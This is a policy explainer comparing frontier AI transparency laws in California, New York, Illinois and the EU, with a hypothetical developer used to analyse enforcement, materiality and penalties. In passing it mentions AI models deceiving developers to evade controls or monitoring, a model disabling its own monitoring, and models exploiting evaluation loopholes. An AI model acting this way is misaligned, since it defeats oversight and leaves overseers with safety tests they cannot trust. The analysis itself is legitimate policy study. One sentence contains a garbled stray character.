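# How vague disclosure duties in frontier AI transparency laws can be enforced

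## What do these laws ask AI developers to disclose, and why are the duties hard to enforce?

Frontier AI transparency laws require companies that train the most capable AI models to publish how they assess and limit the risk of a disaster, and to report serious incidents to the authorities. California became the first US state to pass one when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) reached its final form on March 27, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first of the three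 to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the European Union's AI Act with these laws, since they also require developers to document and disclose how they handle AI risks.

In all three states the duties apply to a "frontier developer", a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a critique of SB 53, predicted that the act would in practice apply to five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

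The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of SB 53, forbids a frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The full act, reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

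Suppose a developer releases a model and writes in the accompanying report that it gives no expert-level help with biological weapons, but an official in the Attorney General's office suspects that the claim is wrong. What would she need?

She would need to know what the developer's own tests found and whether the sentence departs from those findings. She would also have to argue that the gap was material, meaning important enough to matter legally. The ban does not cover a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. The exception fails if either condition does, but both depend on what the people who wrote the sentence knew, or had reason to believe, on the day they published it. The act does not specify which side must prove good faith. She would not need to show that anyone was harmed. But the developer holds almost all the evidence she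 would need, including test logs, drafts, and messages between the staff who ran the tests and the staff who described them.

This is a qualitative disclosure duty, a legal duty that sets a quality the disclosure must have (accurate, complete, timely) without listing every item the developer must disclose. Much of what the state laws require is of this kind, and how hard it is to enforce depends on the kind of document.

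### The documents

The other disclosures refer back to the frontier AI framework, which a large developer writes and publishes on its own website. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, which the company chooses itself, the safeguards that follow, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of the company's own internal use. New York's wording, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is a little firmer because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics, but neither wording specifies how much detail is enough. In each state the developer must also comply with what it has written, and must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Companies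 were publishing such frameworks before the law required them to. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, when most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Companies usually include it in a longer document that they call a system card or model card. Seven of the report's items are simple: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did to follow its framework. No rule sets how long or specific these summaries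 must be.

California's act treats a model as deployed once a third party can use it, so a model used only by the company's own staff triggers no transparency report, however capable it is. The internal-use summary covers part of that gap. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Only a handful of officials with a specific need to know can read the summary, which is exempt from the state's public records law. Developers send the equivalent to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and to the state emergency management agency in Illinois.

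Incident reports go to the same offices. Any frontier developer must file one when it discovers a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorized access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

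Only the deception case can arise without harm. The report contains only a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public may also file reports, but they cannot read those filed by developers. California will publish only anonymized and aggregated information, once a year, starting in January 2027.

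Only Illinois requires an audit report. Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to examine and report on whether they have complied with the act's framework and disclosure duties. The developer receives the full report, while the public, the state agency and the Attorney General get a redacted copy.

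All three states let developers redact their published documents as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. A published document may therefore have a fuller version that only the company has seen.

### Rules and standards

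An old distinction in legal theory, between rules and standards, applies here. A rule fixes its content in advance, such as "file this figure by this date". A standard names a quality, such as "be accurate" or "act reasonably", and leaves someone to decide later what it required in a particular case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules typically cost more to create, because lawmakers have to decide the details beforehand. Standards typically cost more to apply, both for people working out what they may do and for the courts that judge them afterwards.

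The trade-off fits in one line. Let a rule cost *R* to write and *r* each time somebody applies it, and let a standard cost *S* and *s*. On Kaplow's account *R* is usually larger than *S*, while *r* is smaller than *s*. Over *n* applications the rule is the cheaper choice when

*n*(*s* − *r*) > *R* − *S*.

A rule suits a duty that thousands of firms meet every week. Lawmakers have some reason to choose a standard when only a few companies must meet the duty, at each model release, and the tests change from year to year, because the duty applies rarely and a rule would need frequent rewriting. That is probably the best case for the way these statutes are drafted. But the duty also applies outside court, whenever an employee at a developer has to decide what "misleading" rules out. A standard whose content is settled only afterward gives these employees less guidance, and Kaplow also argues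 that people follow a rule more closely than a standard when they can easily find out what the rule requires.

His comparison also assumes that everyone knows the costs. But a frontier developer knows far more than any regulator about its models and what further testing would cost, and under a standard it can use that advantage when arguing about what was reasonable.

In a later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) distinguished a law's level of detail, meaning how finely it divides up behavior, from when its content is decided. The framework duty looks precise because it lists ten topics, and an official can check whether a framework has a passage on each. But whether the passage on thresholds is any good still has to be decided afterwards.

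The statutes mix rules and standards. Illinois, for example, has a clear rule that a large developer must file a disclosure statement with its names, its addresses, its owners above a set percentage and three contact persons. Most of that is easy to check, as are the release date and supported languages in a transparency report. The risk summaries are the part that concerns catastrophic risk, and they are standards. The California legislature's findings in SB 53 call for "[m]andatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and New York's findings use nearly the same words. Yet both laws let each developer decide the form of its summaries, and California's law only encourages developers to match industry best practice. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) includes a section on rulemaking authority, so the new office could turn some of the standards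 into rules without another statute.

### Completeness, accuracy and timeliness

A disclosure can fail in several ways, and an enforcer has to look in a different place for each kind of failure. The examples below use an invented developer, Northfield.

A statement is accurate if it matches the facts. Northfield claims in its transparency report that outside evaluators tested the model it released. They tested an earlier version, before a last round of training made it better at chemistry. To show that the claim is false, someone has to compare one sentence with one set of records.

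Completeness concerns what a report leaves out. Suppose Northfield ran five tests of biological capability and summarized only the four with reassuring results. In the fifth, the model crossed the company's own danger threshold. Every sentence in the report is true, so the enforcer has no suspicious sentence to start from and has to know what else was in the company's files. Whether such an omission is unlawful depends on how a court reads "misleading" and "summaries".

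Timeliness depends on when a company discovered an incident and when it reported it. On March 3, Northfield's safety staff establish that a model in ordinary use has been disabling its own monitoring, in a way that meets the definition of a critical safety incident. The company reports this fully and truthfully on March 30, 27 days later, but California allows only 15 days from discovery. The dispute will be over when the company "discovered" the incident, which again depends on internal messages.

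These qualities can conflict. A developer that reports an incident quickly will know less about it at the time, so all three states let the developer file an amended report later.

A company might report its test results accurately and still give readers a wrong picture of the model. Bengio and colleagues found that safety testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. It would be hard to call such a report a breach if the company believed the results and had no good reason to doubt them. The case for a breach would be stronger if its staff did have doubts, but an outsider would not know about them.

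### From a duty to a penalty

Enforcing any of these duties takes four steps: defining the duty, detecting a breach, proving it, and imposing a consequence. Failure at any step is enough to stop a case.

As Stanford Law School's critique points out, SB 53 does not define an adequate risk assessment or require any particular test, so companies describe what they are doing without having to prove that it works. But a large developer must comply with its own framework, so if it promises a specific test before every release, that promise gives an enforcer the requirement that the law itself lacks. This also means a company can lower its legal exposure by promising less or using vaguer language.

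Detection is often the weakest step in enforcement, because the developer holds most of the evidence. The law firm Akerman observes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. It loosely compares the Illinois approach to federal securities law, where the state requires disclosure but leaves the public to judge the product. Outsiders can judge only what they can see. They may notice that a framework promises a test that the transparency report never mentions, or that a model behaves in ways its report ruled out, but they cannot notice Northfield's fifth test. To detect that kind of failure, California relies mostly on insiders, and SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report violations to the Attorney General. Illinois also uses auditors and requires risk summaries in machine-readable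 form "to facilitate verification of model claims". This format makes summaries easier to compare with each other, but it doesn't give outsiders the underlying test data.

Some breaches are easy to detect. If a developer releases a model without a transparency report, anyone can see online that the report is missing. The dispute then returns to whether the release counts as a "substantially modified version" or a minor update that needed no report.

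An investigator can start to prove a violation only after someone suspects one. The duty to keep unredacted originals for five years should mean that the evidence still exists when she asks for it, but it doesn't help her detect a violation in the first place. Even if she has the test logs, experts may disagree about what the tests measured, and the developer may argue that it acted in good faith.

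California's civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, which is also Mayer Brown's interpretation in *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), so a smaller frontier developer that makes a false statement breaks the act but does not face a fine under it. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum from $10 million and, in the same round, added the good-faith exception, which made violations harder to prove.

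The expected fine also depends on how likely a breach is to be detected. If one breach in ten were detected and each of those drew the maximum fine, the expected fine for a breach would be $100,000, or 0.02 percent of the revenue at which a developer starts to count as large. If one in two were detected, the expected fine would be $500,000 with the same maximum.

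## How do the California, New York, Illinois and EU duties compare?

The California, New York and Illinois acts follow one core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and long passages match almost word for word, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the ten framework topics and the ban on false statements. The EU's AI Act instead regulates AI in general, with one chapter on "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. A large frontier developer that offers its models in all four places has to comply with all four laws.

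Two of these laws have changed since their adoption. Governor Hochul first signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article before it took effect and replaced it. The EU revised the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 101*, shows no change to the article on fines for providers of general-purpose models. A May 2026 copy of SB 53's penalty section, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), has only the original source note and lists no amendments.

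| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York | Same thresholds as California | Providers of general-purpose AI models; extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
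| What they must disclose | Framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries, incidents | Same, plus a registration statement | Same as New York, plus a yearly audit report | Technical documentation, a summary of training content, serious incidents (systemic risk only), and answers to the Commission's requests |
| Words that set the quality | "materially false or misleading statement"; "compliant document"; in the findings, "timely and accurate" | Same, plus "in detail" for the framework | "materially false or misleading statement"; "compliant document" | "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" |
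| Public or confidential | Framework and transparency report public; the rest confidential | Same, plus a public list of registered developers | Same as New York; redacted audit report public | Mostly confidential; training summary public |
| Redactions | In published documents, for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance | Same | Same, including in the audit report | No general right to redact answers to the Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
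| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; state office for registration | Attorney General; state agency for registration | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per subsequent violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

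Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that some obligations in the Illinois act, including the framework duty, start a year after the act itself. The duty to publish a transparency report has no such delay. During 2027, a large developer must therefore apparently summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This gap probably won't matter much in practice, because California already requires a framework.

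### The words that set the quality

The phrase "complete, accurate and timely" does not appear in any of the three state acts or in the EU articles on general-purpose models. The closest wording is in the legislative findings that open the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's amended act, which both call for mandatory disclosure to give the government and the public "timely and accurate information". The Illinois act has no findings.

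A legislative finding explains why lawmakers passed an act but creates no duty, so an attorney general cannot seek a fine for breaching it. In California, a finding could still help her in a close case, because SB 53 directs courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes. She could argue that a court should resolve an unclear passage in favor of accuracy.

In the operative text of the state acts, the duty to be accurate comes from the ban on materially false or misleading statements. The ban does not name any particular document, so its wording covers blog posts, executives' interviews and confidential filings as well as transparency reports.

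The completeness requirements are worded more plainly. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "all of the following" topics, and the basic transparency report must contain "all of the following" items. A large developer must also add summaries of "all of the following" to its report. The penalty clause applies to a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document", and a large developer's transparency report is not compliant if it has no passage on outside evaluators.

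This gives an enforcer a second way to bring a case, one that is easier in one respect. The good-faith exception applies only to the subdivision on false statements, and the clause on noncompliant documents has no such exception and no materiality test. A developer that leaves out a required summary therefore cannot defend itself by showing that it acted in good faith, though a court would presumably consider good faith when setting the fine, which depends on the severity of the violation.

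The route works best when a report omits a required item altogether. It would be harder to use against Northfield, the hypothetical developer that ran five tests of biological capability and summarized only the four with reassuring results, because its report does contain a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The Attorney General would have to argue that a summary that omits the worst result does not meet the duty, and Northfield would reply that every summary leaves things out.

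The laws set fixed dates and periods for disclosure, which are rules in Kaplow's sense. For example, a transparency report is due at or before the model's release. New York and Illinois require an incident report within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. All three states set a shorter limit where lives are at risk.

Of the four laws, only the EU's explicitly makes incompleteness punishable. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The article does not require the error to be material, but the Commission must find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". An honest but careless error can therefore lead to a fine under the EU law, and it can under the state laws too, because good faith alone does not satisfy the state exception.

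### Public documents and answers to a regulator

The larger difference is who receives the information and who decides what it must contain. In California, New York and Illinois, the developer writes and publishes a document and chooses its level of detail. An enforcer then has to infer the facts from the published text. The EU act also requires documents, but the regulator can ask the developer questions.

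Article 53 sets out the basic EU duties. A provider must keep technical documentation of its model, including how it trained and tested the model, and must give this to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must also give information to companies that build on the model, and must publish a summary of the training content, for which the Commission has issued a template. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, dates these obligations from August 2, 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then.

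Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the EU's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American states. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a 2025 document with more specific commitments.

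Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation that a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55, along with any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must specify the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. Under Article 92, the Commission may also evaluate the model itself, and Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that refuses access.

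These powers would change the dispute over Northfield's fifth test, because the Commission could in effect turn a standard into a rule for one company on one occasion. Suppose it asks for every biological evaluation that Northfield ran before release, with the date and result of each. If Northfield sends only four of the five, its answer is incomplete, and nobody has to argue about what a fair summary contains.

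The Commission would still have to find out that a fifth test exists. Its own evaluation might help, since a result that showed danger would be hard to reconcile with four reassuring ones. But a company that conceals a test from the public may also conceal it from the Commission, and the threat of a fine would then deter the company only if it thinks someone could expose the test.

None of the state acts has an equivalent of Article 91. A state attorney general who wants Northfield's test logs has to use whatever investigative powers other state laws give her, or sue first and obtain the logs as evidence. The three acts leave those laws intact, because each provides that its duties add to existing obligations and do not limit existing remedies.

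An advantage of publication is that researchers, journalists, rival companies and a developer's own employees can compare a transparency report with how the model behaves or with what they know from inside. They never see most of the EU documentation. The EU system depends more heavily on one regulator, the Commission, having the staff and the will to ask good questions, and the Commission can find an answer incomplete only if it has sent a request.

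The state acts and EU law also differ on models that a company uses only internally. The state acts require no transparency report for these models. In the EU, a provider can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. The European Commission describes an exception for purely internal processes, but models with systemic risk do not qualify. A powerful internal model could therefore fall under the EU duties before any American transparency report is due.

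### Who sees the confidential filings

The state acts also require some confidential submissions, and the official who can sue does not always have a clear right to see them. California's Office of Emergency Services may forward incident reports to appropriate state agencies, but SB 53 has no similar clause for the internal-use summaries. Only the Attorney General can seek a fine against a large developer that sends a noncompliant summary, but the act does not settle whether the Attorney General's lawyers have the "specific need to know" required for access.

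New York's office may forward both kinds of document to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General. In Illinois, developers file incident reports directly with the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The Illinois Attorney General also shares responsibility for protecting reports on internal use, which implies access to them. Of the three arrangements, Illinois's gives the enforcer the best chance of noticing that a confidential filing contradicts a public one.

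The right to redact does not cover internal-use summaries. In all three states, it applies when a developer "publishes" documents, and these summaries go only to officials. But the developer writes the summary and can leave out a sensitive detail without having to indicate the omission.

The state laws also differ in who controls the timing of internal-use summaries. A California developer can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by notifying the office in writing, while in New York and Illinois the state body has to agree to the change.

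New York and Illinois also require large developers to register, while California does not. Both states publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can see which developers accept that the act covers them. Registered companies pay proportional shares of the cost of administering the acts, which gives the new offices funding that does not depend on winning fines.

### Who can add detail later

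An agency with the power to define the vague words in these acts could make many of them more precise without a new statute. The agencies differ greatly in how much of this power they have.

California's Office of Emergency Services has the least rulemaking power. It may adopt regulations only to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least roughly equivalent to the state's own. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and if it does, breaking that standard violates SB 53. The office also runs the channel for incident reports, but SB 53 itself fixes the four items a report must contain. Nothing in SB 53 lets the office define what a "summary" must include or which tests a risk assessment must cover.

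Another California agency, the Department of Technology, must review the act every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend whether the Legislature should update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify that the act covers a particular company or model. The review does not cover the content of the disclosures, so more detail about that content would have to come from the Legislature, court decisions, or the promises developers make in their own frameworks.

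New York's office has much broader authority. It may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements". The act's examples include providing information after a critical safety incident and delivering frameworks to the office. A developer could object that the power to consider new requirements does not include the power to impose them. The office could answer that it already has general rulemaking power, and that the examples would be pointless if it could never act on them.

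New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, is new and was still small in the autumn of 2026. In September the governor appointed its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The governor also said she was exploring ways to build on the act.

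National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that by November the state had opened its registration portal and the department had issued guidance with quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries. Such guidance tells developers what the department expects, but it generally doesn't have the legal force of a regulation. The state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit the same month.

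New York is also getting a new AI evaluation center at Binghamton University, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The center starts with $55 million in donations and capital. It will test advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review the frameworks that companies submit. The act itself only requires companies to publish their frameworks, so a regular duty to submit them may depend on the office's power to make rules.

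Illinois is closer to California. Its act has no general rulemaking clause. The state's emergency management agency sets up the incident-reporting channel with the Attorney General, recommends changes to the act in a yearly report starting in 2029, and must designate equivalent federal standards on its website. A designated federal standard can replace the whole act in Illinois, but only incident reporting in California and New York. The Illinois agency may designate only a standard that also requires independent audits.

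The Illinois act requires the registration statement to contain "all the information required by the Agency", and New York's act uses nearly the same words. Read broadly, this wording could let officials add questions about safety testing to the form. But the specific list that follows covers only identity, addresses, ownership and contacts, and a developer would argue that lawmakers who wanted test results in a registration form would probably have mentioned them.

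The European Commission can add detail to the EU duties by changing the annexes that list the contents of the technical documentation, issuing guidance, and approving codes of practice. Under Article 101, it must also take commitments made in a code into account when it sets the amount of a fine. The Commission specifies in each Article 91 request what the provider must supply, so it can ask one company for particular figures without first writing a rule for every company.

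No federal statute in the United States imposes these duties. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation at the start of December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The bill originally aimed to bar new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but a revised outline of November 19 would leave more protective state laws in force (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

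*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress takes office in January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

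The federal government can already limit SB 53 through contracts, without passing a statute. Where the act "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body, the contract takes precedence. For example, a confidentiality term in a defense contract might keep information out of the developer's transparency report that California would otherwise require it to include.

### What one false statement could cost

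Suppose Northfield has a yearly turnover of $20 billion and promises in its framework that outside evaluators will test every model in its final form. The evaluators test an earlier version instead, but Northfield states in its transparency report that they tested the released model. This false statement stays online for 90 days. Assume that it is material and that the good-faith exception does not apply.

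If this counts as one violation, the maximum penalty in California is $1 million, or 0.005 percent of Northfield's turnover. The EU maximum for a company of its size is 3 percent of turnover, or $600 million. To reach that sum, California's Attorney General would have to prove 600 separate violations and win the maximum penalty for each. New York or Illinois would need to prove 201, because the maximum rises to $3 million for each violation after the first.

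Nearly everything therefore depends on what counts as one violation, and SB 53 does not define it. At least three ways of counting are arguable:

- **One course of conduct.** Northfield misdescribed one round of testing, so there is one violation. The maximum is $1 million in each state.
- **One violation for each ground in the penalty clause.** Northfield broke its own framework, made a false statement about it, and published a report without a correct account of the evaluators' role. Three violations could cost $3 million in California and up to $7 million in New York or Illinois.
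- **One violation for each day.** Over 90 days the maximum is $90 million in California. In New York or Illinois it is $268 million, if every day after the first counts as a subsequent violation.

Under the California clause, the same sentence could cost Northfield up to $1 million if it counts as one violation, or up to $90 million if violations are counted daily. Daily counting for a full year would bring the maximum to $365 million in California, still well below the EU ceiling, and to $1.093 billion in New York or Illinois.

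Other California statutes cast doubt on counting each day of a breach as a separate violation of SB 53. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, part of a neighboring AI law, explicitly treats each day as a "discrete violation". The fine is $5,000 per violation, so a 90-day breach would cost $450,000. *Financial Code section 5310*, like SB 53, starts from a maximum of $1 million, but it allows up to $1 million a day for a continuing violation, with a general ceiling of $5 million. Northfield's lawyers would argue that the legislature wrote daily rules into these laws and deliberately left one out of SB 53.

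The same argument can be made from the text of the New York and Illinois acts. Both set a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a large developer fails to register or to correct false information in its registration, but neither mentions daily counting in its clause on false safety statements. The registration penalty has no materiality test or good-faith exception, and the state body can impose it after a hearing without going to court. A false office address is therefore easier to punish than a false claim about biological weapons, although Northfield would pay only $90,000 for leaving the address uncorrected for 90 days.

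An attorney general might reply that the $5,000 rule suits small, continuous breaches, while SB 53 accounts for a long-lasting falsehood by tying the penalty to severity. She could also ask the court to count each new publication of the claim as a separate violation, for instance in a later framework or in the report on the next model. That seems a more natural reading than counting each day, because the developer makes a new statement each time.

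"Subsequent violation" is unclear as well. It could mean any violation after the first, even within the same document, or only one that follows an earlier court judgment. Under the second reading, Northfield would owe at most $3 million for its three violations in New York, rather than $7 million.

All three states can also act against Northfield over the same report, because each has its own ban and its own penalty. Once all three acts are in force, the combined maximum penalty is $3 million if each state treats the sentence as a single first violation.

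The EU ceiling depends on turnover rather than the number of violations, and the duration of an infringement is one factor the Commission weighs when it sets the fine. The text refers to the provider's turnover, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* takes this to mean the turnover of the whole corporate group. If Northfield belonged to a group with $200 billion in turnover, the maximum under that reading would be $6 billion.

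The $600 million EU fine also doesn't automatically apply to the same sentence. Article 101 covers breaches of the AI Act and wrong answers to the Commission, but it does not generally ban false public statements about risk. If Northfield publishes the claim about its evaluators only on its American website, California can act at once. The EU could fine Northfield for misleading information if the Commission asked about outside testing and Northfield repeated the claim in its answer.

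Both figures are maximums, and an actual fine could be far lower. A state attorney general has to persuade a court before the company owes anything, whereas the Commission itself decides on the fine, after sending the company its preliminary findings and hearing its reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

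Besides imposing fines, the Commission may request under Article 93 that a provider take corrective measures, such as restricting or withdrawing a model. A provider that ignores the request risks a further fine. The state acts provide only for monetary penalties when a developer makes a false safety statement.

A high maximum fine can partly make up for a low chance of detection. California's expected fine of $100,000 was based on the state detecting one breach in ten. For a company of Northfield's size, the EU maximum would give the same expected fine if the Commission detected one in 6,000. Fines will not always be set at the maximum, but the EU could fine Northfield far less than that and still give it a stronger financial reason to be careful than California does.

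The difference is even greater for small companies. A frontier developer with €100 million in annual turnover is not "large", so the main state penalties do not apply to it. In the EU, it could be fined up to €15 million, or 15 percent of its annual turnover, because that fixed maximum applies to every provider with less than €500 million in turnover.

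## When is a disclosure false, misleading or incomplete in law?

Suppose Northfield's system card has a passage on biological weapons that describes the four reassuring tests, leaves out the fifth, and ends with "We found no significant risk." Whether that sentence breaks SB 53 depends on words that the act does not define, such as "materially", "misleading" and "good faith". The ban on false statements took effect only in January 2026, so a judge would have to borrow much of the meaning of these words from older law, especially the law on what companies tell investors. New York and Illinois use nearly the same words, so the same questions will come up there.

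### What the state would have to prove

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It也 has a second ban, which binds only large developers and covers statements about how they implement and comply with their own frameworks. To win a penalty, the Attorney General would have to show that Northfield is a large developer, that it made the statement, that the statement concerned one of these subjects, and that it was materially false or misleading. She would not have to show that Northfield intended to deceive anyone under either ban.

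Northfield didn't specify which risk it meant, but the sentence appears in a passage on biological weapons, so the subject is fairly clear. If the same words ended a passage on racial bias or bad medical advice, they would probably fall outside both bans. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form without a foundation model. Northfield might argue that the model only repeated textbook material in the fifth test, and the state would then need an expert to show that the model's output went beyond that material.

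Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the definition as arbitrary and difficult to prove because it requires such a large harm from a single incident. Proof is easier in a case about a false statement, where the state has to prove the facts that the statement describes. A claim that outside experts tested a model for weapons risk can be false even if the model is harmless. A denial such as "the model poses no catastrophic risk" would be harder to challenge, since the state might have to prove that the risk existed. Northfield's wording helps the state because "we found" is a claim about test results, which the state could disprove with the company's own logs.

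The state would have to prove that these points are more likely true than not, which is the usual civil standard. It's less clear who must prove the good-faith exception. California courts generally expect a party that relies on a statutory exception to prove that it applies, which would put the burden on Northfield. Northfield could reply that the ban "does not apply" to statements covered by the exception, so the state must disprove the exception as part of its own case.

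SB 53's good-faith exception does not expressly assign the burden of proof, so a court would probably apply the general rule. The legislature did assign the burden expressly in the act's whistleblower protections. Once an employee shows that protected whistleblowing contributed to retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

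### When a falsehood is material

A system card that gives the wrong month for a biology test contains a false statement, but hardly anyone would care. US courts worked out how to separate trivial errors from important ones mostly in securities cases. The main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5 (reproduced in *ESG Securities Fraud*, 2022), forbids "any untrue statement of a material fact" in connection with buying or selling a security.

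The US Supreme Court defined "material" in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). TSC had asked its shareholders to approve the sale of its assets to National Industries, which already held about a third of the voting shares. Northway, a shareholder, complained that TSC had left out facts about National's control over the company. The lower court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court found that threshold too low, because managers who feared liability would bury shareholders in trivial information. It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. In other words, disclosing the fact would have to significantly change the "total mix" of available information.

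Northfield could use the total-mix test if it had described the fifth result plainly in an appendix, or if other researchers had already published the same finding. Otherwise, the state has a good argument. Northfield chose the danger threshold itself and published it in its framework, so it can hardly argue that a result above the threshold is a minor detail.

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was discussing a merger with another company. Shareholders who had sold their shares before the merger sued. The Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on weighing the probability that it will occur against its magnitude if it does. If *p* is the probability and *M* the magnitude, a rough measure of importance is

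*p* × *M*.

The court did not set a cut-off or a formula, but multiplying probability by magnitude shows why a remote event can matter. A one-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people has the same expected toll, ten deaths, as an accident that is certain to kill ten. Under SB 53 the magnitude is always large, since catastrophic risk covers only mass casualties and very large property damage, so even a finding that points to a small probability could be material. But the definition also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", which should exclude far-fetched scenarios.

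The weak point is *p*, because nobody can estimate with much confidence how likely a particular model is to contribute to a biological attack. The court in *Basic* faced a milder version of this problem and suggested looking at the company's conduct, such as board resolutions, instructions to bankers and actual negotiations. An investigator could look for similar signs at Northfield. If its executives delayed the release after the fifth test, or called in outside biologists, the company would struggle to argue later that the result was unimportant.

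### Important to whom?

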